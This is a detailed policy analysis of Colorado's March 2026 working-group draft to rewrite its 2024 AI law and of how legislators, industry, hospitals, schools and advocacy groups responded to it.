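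The right to cure may have been one of the points the group disagreed on. In May, Burrows called it a sticking point for the group, according to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The article also said the group had left the right to cure out of its draft. That cannot be correct as written, because the March draft gave companies 90 days to fix a violation, as The Sum & Substance reported when the draft came out. Burrows was objecting in May to a new clause that would end the right to cure after three years, so The Gazette probably meant that the group had left out an expiry date. If so, some members may have asked for one in March, and Burrows would have opposed it.

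Still, a conditional yes was a concession from some of these groups. When the technology association opposed Rodriguez's repair bill in May 2025, Morris Saunders said it would have requested amendments if it had considered the bill an improvement. In March 2026 the association approved the draft and requested amendments, so by her standard it considered the draft an improvement.

Members also told legislators in May that the vote was "unanimous." They had agreed only that this draft was a better starting point than the 2024 law or another deadlock. Polis's announcement implied much broader agreement, though even this limited consensus was more than anyone had achieved in the previous two years.

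### Polis's support

Polis said he looked forward to "supporting the recommended framework as legislation moves through the process". He emphasized that people would receive notice before an automated system helped make a life-altering decision about them, more information if the decision went against them, and a chance to correct errors and request a human review. He did not mention that a company could refuse the review if it was not commercially reasonable.

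In May 2024, he had signed the original law "with reservations". Argento and Gordon quote his letter from the signing, in which he expressed concern about the law's effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements" and asked legislators to amend it to fit "evidence based findings". The Gazette described a "stark contrast" between the two statements.

Polis described the two texts differently mostly because the texts themselves were different. In 2024 he had complained about a complex compliance regime, and the working group removed most of it, so he could support the draft without having changed his mind.

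But one of his objections still applied. He had wanted Congress to set a national policy so that companies would not face different rules in each state, and his October letter to the working group repeated that "Colorado should not go it alone." Congress had not done so by March, and the draft still proposed a state law. The governor's office now described the aim as "ensuring that Colorado is not left on an island", which a lighter state law could at least partly achieve.

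### No legislators and no plan for the Capitol

Titone told StateScoop by email that none of the legislators who would have to pass the bill had taken part in writing it, and that "this was by design because of open meeting laws." She did not go into detail, but Colorado's open meetings law requires legislators to discuss much of their public business in the open, so Polis presumably could not have put several of them in the group and kept its meetings private.

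Polis had given another reason in October, when he said he was asking "those who know this issue best" to develop a framework "without elected officials in the room." The two explanations are compatible. Leaving out elected officials also meant the members could negotiate without Rodriguez, who had led the previous task force and sponsored two attempts to rewrite his own law.

Meeting in private probably made it easier to compromise, because a lobby group's president can offer a concession and withdraw it the next morning without having to explain herself to her members. But outsiders could not see which concessions the working group's members had traded for which, so a legislator who changed one clause might unknowingly undo a bargain over another. By May, according to Axios, critics of the bill were treating its closed-door origins as a warning sign.

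Members of the working group told Coltrain and Klamann that they had not established a process for getting a bill through the legislature, and it was not yet clear who would sponsor one. Furman and others wanted to keep the members aligned as lawmakers and outside interests proposed amendments. But most members had their own amendments to propose, and the reports do not describe any rule for deciding which ones the group would support, or whether members could oppose the bill if legislators rejected their amendments.

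Robinson, of the ACLU, said it would be interesting to see whether the task force could stick together, and described the process from there as "clear as mud". The sponsors did not introduce a bill until 1 May, twelve days before the legislature had to adjourn.

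## How did the sponsors of the 2024 law respond?

Three Democrats were the main sponsors of the 2024 law, and none of them had helped write its proposed replacement. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez was guarded when the draft came out on 17 March, but the next day he said he was willing to sponsor it. Representative Brianna Titone called the draft a good starting point and doubted it would pass the legislature unchanged. The March news coverage contains no statement from Representative Manny Rutinel.

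### Rodriguez's first two days

Coltrain and Klamann reported that on Tuesday 17 March, Rodriguez had not yet reviewed the draft and declined through a spokeswoman to comment to The Denver Post. He did speak to Colorado Public Radio, whose story KUNC ran as *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). He said he appreciated the group's work and looked forward to reading the recommendations, but "the devil's in the details." The Gazette reported that he would review the draft over the coming days.

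He had told the governor's office that his priority was for consumers to know "that they have access to the decision, and an opportunity to correct". He called these his "core values" and said he wanted the law to have teeth. He seems to have meant that people should know when AI was involved in a decision about them, have access to that decision, and be able to correct errors.

By Wednesday he was more positive, telling Axios Denver that parts of the draft needed tweaks but that he appreciated the group "not throwing the baby out with the bath water." He still had to vet the text, according to Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026).

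Axios also reported that Rodriguez was reassured that the group had kept important provisions on transparency and discrimination. That was a generous view of the discrimination provisions. The draft said that using an automated system was no defense to a discrimination claim, and it divided fault between the companies involved. But as MultiState pointed out, it removed the 2024 law's own discrimination standard and relied on existing law instead. Rodriguez may have meant only that discrimination would remain illegal, or he may not have read the draft closely yet.

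### Titone's doubts and Rutinel's silence

In two statements that week, Titone spoke more about the draft's prospects than its contents. She told Colorado Public Radio on 17 March that the recommendations were a good place to start, but that it was unclear whether such a bill could pass without significant changes. She said the voting members had attached many caveats to their yes votes, and that the draft was a meaningful step forward "only if the proposed bill can stay on this trajectory".

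She told StateScoop by email that she was encouraged that the members had compromised so much. But she said that no legislators had taken part and that there was "no telling" how a bill would be introduced and changed. She did not say which changes she feared, but the technology industry might have sought a weaker bill, and her fellow Democrats might have tried to restore parts of the 2024 law.

Neither statement, as reported, mentions the removal of the duty of care or the impact assessments. Titone also did not object to the new start date of 1 January 2027, although she had opposed earlier delays. In May 2025 she resisted a last-minute attempt to postpone the law to the start of 2027, according to TSS Colorado's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*. That August she took her name off the bill that moved the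 date to June 2026, telling The Colorado Sun, "I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road."

The March draft would have put the new rules into effect on the same date she had opposed in 2025. She may have found a delay easier to accept with an agreed replacement, but she did not say so.

Rutinel was running for Congress as a Democrat in the 8th district, according to a list of candidates beside Colorado Pols' *AI* (2025), a political blog post. He may have been busy with the campaign, or reporters may not have asked him about the draft, so his silence is not evidence that he supported or opposed it. Neither he nor Titone became a prime sponsor of SB 26-189, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the official bill page.

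### What Rodriguez had already given up

Rodriguez's "core values" left out the most demanding parts of his own law, risk assessments and a duty to prevent discrimination. He had been prepared to drop both in August 2025. In Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), a law firm's podcast that aired on 8 January, he said he had wanted to cut his bill back to "just pure disclosures and a right to correct", which is much the same as his list in March.

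Rodriguez still did not think the assessments were unreasonable. After the podcast's host mentioned reports that President Trump might act against "onerous" state AI laws, Rodriguez asked whether requiring a risk assessment was really onerous. He said the 2024 law was "really asking them to try" and described it as a chassis on which legislators could later build rules for particular industries.

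Rodriguez said he would not have to change the law at all if he got "really lucky". But he expected to make a few repairs, such as protecting banks' fraud detection, clarifying which businesses the law covered, and perhaps giving the attorney general broader power to write rules. One person on his earlier task force had photographs of medical equipment on a website, and a lawyer had advised that the law applied because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez thought this was plainly wrong, since the business was not discriminating against anyone.

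The working group made versions of all these repairs, but it also removed the assessments and the duty of care. In May, Rodriguez privately tried to restore the assessments before agreeing to leave them out, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). So his March list was probably the least he would accept rather than everything he wanted.

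### Did the draft meet his tests?

Suppose a Denver property company uses scoring software and rejects a rental applicant. Her score is low because the software's data includes the eviction of someone else with the same name.

The draft largely met the test of whether the applicant would know that AI was involved. The company would have to post a notice that it used such systems for important decisions, and if it rejected her, it would have to describe the software's role in her case. If it accepted her, she would see only the general notice.

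The biggest gap was in health care, the first area Rodriguez named on the podcast when listing the 2024 law's main areas. The draft exempted most hospital decisions about patients, so someone who was refused a treatment might never learn that software had influenced the refusal.

The AI Policy Working Group's draft also dropped the 2024 law's requirement that companies tell people when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. The draft would have replaced that whole part of Colorado's statutes without including a similar rule, so it would not have required a company to identify a customer service chatbot as one. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared on the podcast with Rodriguez, recalled that the senator had felt "passionately" about the requirement while the 2024 law was being drafted. Rodriguez's remarks on 17 March were about decisions, so this was not strictly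 one of his tests.

Whether the draft met this test depends on what he meant by "access". The rejected applicant would get a description of the decision and could ask where the data came from. The company could withhold trade secrets and would have to name only sources that it reasonably knew of or that the software maker had given it.

But the company would not have to tell her why her score was low. On the podcast, Rodriguez had said that the 2024 law would "hopefully give them the reason for the decision". If he still wanted that in March, the draft only partly provided it. The attorney general could write rules on how companies should describe the software's role, and those rules might have led companies to give some of the reasons.

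The applicant could ask the company for her personal data, find the eviction and request a correction. Her right to do this would be clearer than a job applicant's, because the state privacy law the draft relied on already covered ordinary consumers.

But correcting the record would not get her the apartment. She would still need a human review, and the company would not have to keep the apartment empty while she waited for one. It could also refuse the review as commercially unreasonable. Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* reported in March that the proposal's language did not appear to guarantee a human review.

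So the draft met this test for errors in the data, but only partly for mistaken decisions. Rodriguez had talked on the podcast about letting people "correct or appeal or change the decision" if it was based on false information, which suggests he cared about both.

"Teeth" is the hardest test to apply because the March reports do not explain what Rodriguez meant by the word. He probably did not mean a right for individuals to sue. His own law did not create one, and he mentioned this on the podcast without regret, just before saying that legislators had tried not to stifle innovation.

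The maximum fine was apparently the same too, because the draft treated violations as deceptive trade practices under the same consumer protection act.

But the right to cure would have made it harder for the attorney general to fine companies, since a company that had not broken the rules knowingly or repeatedly could wait for his letter before complying.

The attorney general would also have had less evidence of discrimination to examine. Stauss explained on the podcast that the 2024 law let the attorney general request a company's risk assessments. Under the draft there would be no assessments to request, only records showing that the company had complied with the new notice and review rules, and a company could keep those records perfectly and still use software that discriminated.

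The draft therefore had weaker enforcement than the 2024 law. Rodriguez seems to have thought the right to cure was too generous, at least as a permanent rule. In May he demanded that it expire after three years, according to KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026).

### Why his view carried weight

When the draft came out, nobody had publicly committed to sponsoring it. Rodriguez led the Senate's Democratic majority and had made clear he intended to be involved. Coltrain and Klamann wrote that he had kept a "tight grip" on earlier AI bills. They reported that he had stacked committees to get the votes he wanted and had killed his own bill when it became clear that others would change it in ways he disliked.

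That bill was SB 25-318, from May 2025. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) shows that he also sat on the committee that considered it, moved to postpone it, and voted for the motion.

Reporters gave different reasons for Rodriguez's decision. The Sum & Substance wrote that few participants in his task force backed the bill, while The Colorado Sun attributed the decision to continued objections from the technology industry. Rodriguez told the Sun that "both sides were not happy with the bill." Both explanations could be true, and either way he was able to end the negotiations for that session himself.

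He had similar influence in August, when the special session could not end without some resolution on AI and he settled for a delay.

Supporters of the March draft could have looked for another sponsor. Representative Michael Carter, a Democrat from Aurora, had sponsored a competing bill with industry support in August. But any bill had to pass the Senate, where Rodriguez could have obstructed it. If no bill passed, his own law would take effect, so he had less to lose from a deadlock than the businesses that wanted a replacement.

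However, he had been much better at stopping bills than at getting people to agree on them. Both of his attempts to rewrite the law had failed, while the working group had produced a text that business and consumer representatives would at least vote for. On 18 March he offered to sponsor it, which removed one of the most obvious ways it could fail, but he did not promise to leave the text unchanged.

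## How did business groups, technology companies, schools and hospitals respond?

Four representatives of business and education are on record as supporting the March draft when it came out. They were Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association, the investor Adam Burrows, and Roger Gose, who represented school executives. All four had sat on the working group and helped negotiate the draft. Responses from outside the group are much harder to find.

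The draft met most of the main requests that industry groups had made in December 2024, and it removed some duties that the groups had only asked to soften. But it kept appeals to the company, which the groups had wanted to replace with complaints to the attorney general.

### The Chamber of Commerce

Furman told The Sum & Substance on 17 March that she was particularly happy with how the draft assigned liability and with its bar on any new private right of action. She hoped that "the bulk of the fundamentals" would survive in the legislature, "because it's taken a lot to get to this point."

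Liability had mattered to the Chamber since the failed deal of August 2025. At the time, Denver Business Journal's *Legislators vote to delay Colorado AI law* (2025) quoted Furman's warning that the terms some groups wanted would mean "higher legal risks for all businesses". Those businesses included ones that only buy software, which could have had to pay the software maker's share of a damages award as well as their own.

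The bar on private lawsuits was a smaller gain, because the 2024 law did not let individuals sue either. But consumer advocates could have asked for that right in a new law. Explicit wording also mattered because the draft treated a violation as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection act, which ordinarily lets consumers sue. To prevent such suits, the AI Policy Working Group wrote that any part of that act inconsistent with the attorney general's exclusive authority would not apply.

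Furman also called the draft unfinished because revisions were still coming in. She told Coltrain and Klamann that she hoped it would stay "as intact as it can be", but that "people have opinions in the Legislature." She did not say which revisions, if any, the Chamber wanted.

### The technology association

Morris Saunders was more reserved and praised no particular provision in her statement. Her association voted yes with targeted revisions. She hoped the coming bill would reflect "this progress" and wanted to keep discussing how to combine consumer protection with innovation, KUNC reported.

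The association did not specify in its statement what it wanted to change. It could have wanted small corrections or changes that consumer groups would have opposed.

### The investor who wanted no changes

Burrows was the draft's most enthusiastic supporter in business. He called the 2024 law's reporting requirements and broad definitions "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses" and described the new text as "much more specific — much more surgical". He said his venture capital firm worked with dozens of companies, many in Colorado, and that the 2024 law would have affected all of them.

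The burden on each company would have depended on what it did. A startup with 20 employees that bought a tool to screen job applicants would mainly have had to provide notices and appeals, if it qualified for the 2024 law's small-business exemption. A startup of the same size that sold such a tool would have had all of a developer's duties, because the exemption covered only deployers. Burrows's description fits the seller much better than the buyer.

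He also told The Gazette that the onerous compliance and reporting requirements were all gone, which he called a huge win for businesses and consumers. The proposal would remove the risk programs, assessments and reports to the attorney general, but developers would still have to document their products, and deployers would still have to send notices and keep records. The benefit to consumers is less obvious, since some of the removed requirements were meant to find discrimination before it harmed anyone.

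The Gazette reported that small businesses, schools and hospitals also complained that the 2024 law would penalize them for bias that came from an open-source system (software whose code anyone can use and adapt). The draft only partly addressed this complaint. If a small employer built its own hiring tool on a free, general-purpose model and the model turned out to favor men, the employer would no longer face penalties under the AI law for failing to take reasonable care. But it could still be liable under existing discrimination law, and it might bear that liability alone, because the draft did not hold developers liable for uses they had not intended or marketed.

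### School districts

Gose, a school district's technology director, said small and medium-sized districts could not have complied with the 2024 law because they had neither the money nor the staff.

That is plausible because the 2024 law's exemption stopped at 50 full-time employees, and even a district with only a few schools can employ more than that. A district above the limit would have had to assess every high-risk system it used, including those bought from vendors.

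Gose seems to have most liked the clause on FERPA, the federal student records law. He said districts could follow that law's procedures instead of inventing separate ones for parents and the community. He also thought most of what districts do would no longer require much paperwork.

The draft supports him, because it excludes routine academic administration and student support that do not materially influence a consequential decision. Software that builds a class timetable would normally be exempt, while software that ranks applicants to a selective program would be covered. The exclusion mostly repeats the draft's main test, but it would give a cautious district a specific provision to rely on.

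Gose said the draft would benefit Coloradans "without bringing in unfunded mandates", meaning duties the state imposes without paying for them. That is slightly too generous, because a district that used software to reject a pupil from the selective program would still have to explain the software's role to the parents and give them a way to ask for reconsideration. The legislature would not pay for this, though the cost would probably be small because the district could use its existing channels. The FERPA clause also applied only to decisions about education, so a district that used software to screen applications for teaching jobs would have the same duties as any other employer.

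Gose called the draft "significantly better than SB 205" and hoped it would proceed "without major changes". He did not name anything he still wanted. His position was similar to Burrows's, although it is unclear from the reports whether Gose voted for the draft as written.

### Hospitals

No March statement by the Colorado Hospital Association could be found. Hospitals had representatives on the working group, and one of the last issues the group argued about was how the proposal should treat hospitals. The association may therefore have preferred to make its case in private.

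The Colorado Hospital Association's *Legislative Session Recap 2026*, published that June, said that the 2024 law "was not built with health care in mind". It credited hospital leaders on the governor's task force with securing exemptions for organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and for their business associates. The recap was about SB 26-189, but the March draft already contained a broad exemption of this kind. The association also acknowledged that hospitals would have to follow the new rules when hiring, as they would have under the March draft.

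The Colorado Hospital Association complained of the 2024 law's "vague definitions, sweeping scope, and reporting requirements" in *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page written after the session. It argued that health care, "unlike other industries", was already subject to strict laws on privacy, discrimination and standards of care.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for privacy and clinical standards, because hospitals would otherwise have had to fit new notices and reviews around existing medical rules, and a slow appeal does little for a patient who needs urgent treatment. It is less persuasive for discrimination, because employers, landlords and lenders are also subject to discrimination laws. A general duty not to discriminate also does not require a hospital to tell a patient that software influenced the refusal of her treatment. The working group gave hospitals much more than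 it gave most other deployers, and the March reports do not explain why.

### Trade groups outside the working group

No March statement could be found from the technology trade groups TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance (BSA), though they may have commented privately or to their members. The four main Colorado news reports on the draft's release, in The Denver Post, The Gazette, The Sum & Substance and Colorado Public Radio, did not quote NetChoice, another technology trade group, or any bank, insurer or small-business association. They also did not quote any technology company about the draft.

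Some of these groups had already stated their views on the 2024 law. Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), a letter to Rodriguez's task force, called the law "deeply flawed" and criticized its definitions. The letter is dated 17 December 2025, but it was almost certainly written in December 2024, because the task force finished its work in January 2025. It therefore cannot show what the group thought of the March 2026 proposal.

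BSA issued a critical statement, *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), but only on 4 May, in response to the bill legislators had just introduced. Its concerns may have been about the March text, later changes, or both.

Industry's support may have been less complete than it looks, given the lack of comment from companies outside the negotiations. The business representatives quoted in the news had spent five months bargaining over the text and knew what the other side had conceded. A national software company that had not taken part would have judged only the result.

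### What industry had asked for in December 2024

The amendments that lobby groups requested in 2024 are a better measure of the March 2026 draft than the statements of the people who negotiated it. On 20 December 2024, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce gave the legislative task force a 17-page list, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). They marked it as a draft, so it was not necessarily their final position. Champoux's slide presentation, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (2024), summarized their main requests. It began with the June 2024 statement in which Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised to revise the law.

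The groups wanted to narrow the definition of "algorithmic discrimination" to violations of existing discrimination law, because they considered the phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" potentially vague. The March draft went further and dropped the term "algorithmic discrimination".

The groups had less success in narrowing the definition of a consequential decision. In employment, they wanted it to cover only decisions with a significant effect on hiring, promotion, termination or pay, but the working group kept the broader phrase "employment opportunity". The working group did limit housing to the lease or purchase of residential property, which was close to the groups' request, although they would have covered only a person's primary residence. Covington noted that the draft expanded the term in some ways, such as by covering any "decision, determination, or action", while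 adding new exceptions.

The groups also disliked the "substantial factor" test but were still reviewing their own alternative. The working group replaced that test with the stricter requirement that the system's output materially influence the decision.

The lobby groups wanted a company to satisfy the duty of reasonable care by completing the tasks in the law, instead of gaining only a presumption of compliance, which the attorney general could try to rebut. They did not ask the task force to abolish the duty, and they accepted risk programs and impact assessments in some form. Under their proposals, a company that followed a recognized standard would have satisfied the risk program requirement, and nobody would have had to do an assessment more than once a year.

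The March draft removed all of these duties, which was more than industry had requested. The groups may still have objected to the duties in 2024, but they were proposing amendments to a task force led by the law's author and may have thought repeal was out of reach. By August 2025, Rodriguez himself was willing to give up the duty and the assessments.

The groups opposed making deployers report their own discrimination to the attorney general, arguing that this "may be legally problematic." They also wanted developers to hand over information only when the attorney general had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The draft dropped both reporting duties.

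Dropping the reporting rule was a real loss for enforcement. If a bank found that its software was rejecting qualified Black applicants, it could fix the software without telling anyone about the people it had already turned away, who might never learn that they had a claim. But the rule might also have discouraged some of the testing it depended on, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard.

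The groups asked for a right to cure, which would give companies 90 days to fix a violation, and the March draft included one of that length. Champoux called this restoring the right, since an earlier version of the 2024 bill had included it. But the groups' version was more generous to companies. It would have required the attorney general to tell a company how to fix the violation, and he could have gone to court only if the company failed to do so in time. The March draft let him seek a court order even after a violation was fixed, and its cure period had exceptions.

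The main request that the working group refused was to replace appeals with reports to the attorney general. Suppose a credit union's software recommends rejecting a woman's loan application, and an employee follows the recommendation. Under the lobby groups' plan, the credit union would have told her that an AI system was a substantial factor in the decision, which system it was, and how to report her concerns to the attorney general. He would have used such reports to look for patterns and decide whom to investigate. She would have lost her right to appeal to the credit union, and apparently also the 2024 law's right to correct her data.

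That might have helped future applicants, but it would not have got her the loan. One complaint would probably not start an investigation, and an investigation could take much longer than she could wait. Under the March draft, she could ask the credit union to correct its data and have a person reconsider her application, as long as the review was commercially reasonable.

Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised in June 2024 to send appeals to the attorney general. The working group therefore kept a consumer protection that the state's leaders had once been willing to give up. But its March draft, like the lobby groups' plan, dropped the requirement to give the principal reasons for a rejection.

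The groups wanted to exempt creditors covered by the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. They argued that models used in financial services already faced federal oversight and testing for bias. The hospital association made a similar argument about health care. The working group exempted most hospital decisions about patients, but lenders lost the conditional exemption they had under the 2024 law and gained only the right to combine their notices.

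The working group's answers to the groups' smaller requests were mixed:

| Request in December 2024 | March draft |
|---|---|
| Delay the law to 1 February 2027 | New rules start on 1 January 2027 |
| Limit developers' disclosures to known risks and to intended, contracted uses | Largely granted |
| Do not make developers share dataset cards, which describe training data in detail | Granted; a description of the data categories is enough |
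| Let developers post their public statements somewhere other than their own websites | No public statements required |
| Accept paperwork prepared under similar laws | Granted for some credit, education and health care notices, but not in general |
| Protect confidential information that is not legally a trade secret | Mostly refused, unless another law protects it |
| Exempt systems used only for scientific research | Granted only for drug makers' research under federal oversight |
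| Bar the attorney general from adding requirements by rule | No express bar; he must write rules on notices and may clarify the "materially influence" test |

The last request may have been the most important. The lobby groups had argued that open-ended power to write rules could be unconstitutional, because legislators may not hand lawmaking power to an official. The March draft gave the attorney general a narrower task, to implement and clarify the law. But it left so much undefined that his rules could decide how much a company had to explain to a rejected applicant, so a technology company could reasonably approve of the draft and still worry about those rules.

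Furman was most pleased with the division of liability, which was not on the December 2024 list because the 2024 law had not made software makers share responsibility for their customers' discrimination. Industry began fighting over the issue in August 2025, when Rodriguez proposed joint and several liability. The March draft protected businesses from that proposal, but it expressly stated that a developer could be held liable under state discrimination law when a customer used its product as intended.

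## How did consumer, civil rights and labor groups respond?

Few advocates commented publicly on the March draft when it came out. Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project praised it, and Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado wondered what would happen to it. Both had served on the working group. A week later, a new alliance of 16 organizations published a long statement about AI that did not mention the draft.

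A letter that 13 public interest groups signed in December 2024 is a better guide to what advocates gained and lost. The working group dropped impact assessments and the right to learn the principal reasons for a decision, both of which the signers had defended. It kept the other provisions they had defended, mostly in a weaker form.

### Advocates who had helped write the draft

Molina called the framework "real progress toward fairer technology accountability," Coltrain and Klamann reported. She said her side would try to keep it centered on consumers, make sure it worked in practice, and leave room for later technology and "emerging harms." She did not say which provisions she liked or what she had given up for them.

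Robinson was talking about the legislature when he called the process ahead "clear as mud," and his other quoted comment was about whether the group could stick together. Neither was a criticism of the text. He may have wanted changes to it, as nearly every member did, but the March reports do not describe them.

A third advocate in the group was Adam Fox, deputy director of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, which campaigns for patients. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), a report on a May hearing, identifies him as a member. He does not appear to have commented on the draft in March.

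The responses of unions and disability groups are less clear. The Sum & Substance reported that labor groups took part in the talks but did not name them. Neither the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition nor the Colorado Education Association, a teachers' union, seems to have made a public statement about the draft in March. Both testified for SB 26-189 on 5 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), but that was seven weeks later, and the bill had a shorter cure period than the draft.

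### The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology

The new alliance, known as PART, announced itself on 24 March. Towards Justice's *New Organization Will Protect Everyday Coloradans from Tech Overreach* lists its members:

- **Labor:** the Colorado AFL-CIO, the Colorado Education Association, Communications Workers Local 7799, Teamsters Local 455, the Sheet Metal, Air, Rail and Transportation Workers, and the Boulder chapter of the American Association of University Professors
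- **Civil rights and equality:** the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, the Women's Foundation of Colorado, and the Denver chapter of the A. Philip Randolph Institute
- **Consumers, patients and older people:** AARP Colorado, the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, and the Community Economic Defense Project
- **Law and public policy:** the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Colorado Common Cause, and Towards Justice, a nonprofit law firm that represents workers

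The alliance wanted companies to tell people when AI affects a consequential decision about them. It also wanted people to be able to challenge the outcome and have "recourse when companies cause harm". It cited Consumer Reports polling in which 72 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in job screening and interviews, 66 percent with AI in loan or housing decisions, and 58 percent with AI in diagnosis and treatment.

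Much of the statement attacked large technology companies, which the alliance accused of buying politicians and spying on workers. Dennis Dougherty, head of the Colorado AFL-CIO, said such companies had argued that ride-hailing firms are not taxi companies, lending apps are not lenders, and delivery networks are not employers. He was objecting to their claim that new technology exempts them from old laws. The working group had rejected that argument in a clause saying that using an automated system is no defense to a discrimination or consumer protection claim.

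Travis Hall of CDT complained that automated tools often hide how or why a decision was made, sometimes even from the people who built them. He thought this was a problem for regulators, companies buying the tools, and the person turned down. The draft would have given buyers some documentation, but not the developer's account of how it tested for discrimination.

Fox's comment is the hardest to reconcile with the draft he had helped negotiate. He said most patients do not know when these systems influence their care or coverage, and that health care organizations should not be able to conceal AI systems that harm people. But for most decisions about patients, the draft required hospitals to give only a general notice, which would not tell a patient that software had affected her treatment.

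For coverage decisions, the AI Policy Working Group mostly relied on the state's separate insurance law, though it also proposed letting the insurance commissioner write or update rules on what insurers must tell consumers. If the commissioner acted, patients might have received more information about a refused claim than about a refused treatment. Fox did not mention the hospital exemption in his statement. He may have accepted it to get a deal, or he may have hoped to narrow it later.

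Nobody quoted in the launch statement mentioned the March draft, the working group or the 2024 law. The alliance wrote only that it would "engage on legislation" to bring legislation into line with the alliance's values. At least three of its 16 organizations had people on the working group, which had voted unanimously to send the draft to the legislature, so the launch's timing, a week after the draft, does not by itself show that it was a protest. The alliance did not use the launch to endorse the draft either. A coalition like this could have been useful for defending the draft against industry amendments, demanding more, or both.

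The draft partly met the alliance's first two demands, notice and a chance to challenge the outcome. Whether it offered "recourse" depends on what the alliance meant by the word, since people could still sue over discrimination but not over a missing notice.

Some of the alliance's other complaints concerned practices the draft would barely have covered. The draft would not have stopped a shop from using personal data to charge a customer more, because ordinary retail was not one of the seven domains. It would have covered software that monitored workers only if the software's output influenced a decision on a matter such as pay or dismissal.

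### Groups that did not comment on the draft

Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research center in Washington, do not appear to have commented on the draft in March or April. That spring, before the bill appeared in May, CDT, Towards Justice and the Colorado AFL-CIO seem to have commented only on AI in general, as part of the alliance's launch.

Before the March 2026 proposal, Consumer Reports, CDT, Towards Justice, the AFL-CIO and the ACLU of Colorado gave legislators a two-page defense of the 2024 law, which Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* describes. They emphasized that the law applied only when AI was a substantial factor in an important decision, and that it required companies to analyze their systems for bias. They were responding to attempts to weaken the law, so their defense does not show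 whether they would have supported a negotiated replacement.

EPIC's summary of the changes, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), lists the "important safety and testing requirements" that legislators removed and describes the remaining rights after an adverse decision as limited. It indicates fairly well what EPIC thought of SB 26-189, but EPIC published it on 14 May, two months after the draft.

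### What 13 groups had asked for in December 2024

Six Colorado groups and seven national ones signed the letter, which the Consumer Federation of America has posted. The Colorado signers were the ACLU, the AFL-CIO, the teachers' union AFT-Colorado, the Colorado Fiscal Institute, Teamsters Local 455 and Towards Justice. The national signers were the American Association of People with Disabilities, the Center for American Progress, CDT, the Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Reports, EPIC and TechEquity Action.

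The ACLU of Colorado was the only signer with a representative whom reporters identified as a working group member. Molina's and Fox's organizations had not signed. The letter is therefore useful for judging the draft, but saying that "advocates" abandoned the draft could be misleading.

The groups called the 2024 law a "welcome step" and asked legislators to keep five parts of it: a broad definition of covered systems, notice to consumers, impact assessments, explanations with a right to appeal to a person, and the attorney general's power to write rules. They explained why in *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a slide presentation to the legislature's task force.

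The groups got a broad definition of covered systems, arguably broader than the one they were defending. Most would have preferred a definition like California's, which covers scores, classifications and recommendations that "assist or replace" human judgment. The working group's phrase, "make, guide, or assist", is close to that.

But they had also warned that narrowing the "substantial factor" test would "eviscerate" the law, and the working group did narrow it. They argued that outsiders usually cannot see whether a company uses an automated system, and that companies have reasons to keep quiet because AI decisions are unpopular and disclosure invites scrutiny. If the law lets a company judge for itself whether its system is covered, the company can decide that it is not and send no notice, so nobody outside the company knows there is a decision to challenge.

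The groups gave the example of New York City's ordinance on automated hiring tools, which applied only to tools that effectively replaced or dominated human judgment. An employer could say that a manager made the final choice, even if the manager approved whatever the software recommended. The groups cited a study that found that companies almost totally ignored the ordinance.

The March test was much broader than New York's because a score could count even when a person made the final decision. But the same objection applied, because a company could decide for itself that a score had not changed the outcome and then tell the applicant nothing. The attorney general could have made this harder by writing a rule that presumes a score affected the outcome if the person saw it before deciding.

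Two of the signers, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America, later accepted the test. In July 2026, they and the children's group Fairplay told the attorney general's office that they supported the definitions of ADMT and "materially influence" in SB 26-189. EPIC's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) also asked the attorney general to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" does not exempt a company. Colorado Newsline described SB 26-189 as virtually identical to the March draft apart from the right to cure, so the two groups probably did not think the narrower test had made the law ineffective.

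The groups called even the notice required by the 2024 law "very barebones." They wanted companies to say in advance which personal characteristics a system measured, how it measured them and why they mattered to the decision. They thought this was especially important for people with disabilities. A job applicant who stammers, for example, could ask for another kind of interview if she knew beforehand that software would score her speech in a recorded one. Under the March draft, she might learn only that the employer used automated systems for important decisions.

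The groups wanted people who were rejected to get an explanation they could act on. They pointed to Minnesota's privacy law, which entitles people to learn what they might have done to get a different decision. They argued that a company that could not explain a decision this way should not be allowed to use the system. The working group instead dropped even the requirement to give the principal reasons for a decision.

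The draft kept the right to appeal to a person and gave the reviewer a much clearer standard. It also removed an exception that let a company refuse an appeal when it was not in the consumer's best interest. The groups disliked that exception and had asked why the company would be a better judge of that than the consumer. But the draft's "commercially reasonable" exception is wider, and the company would again be the first to judge whether it applied.

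The attorney general's rules were the only item on the list that the working group clearly strengthened. Its draft required the attorney general to write rules on the letters sent to rejected people. Because so much of the draft was vague, the rulemaking gave advocates another chance to win what they had not won in the talks.

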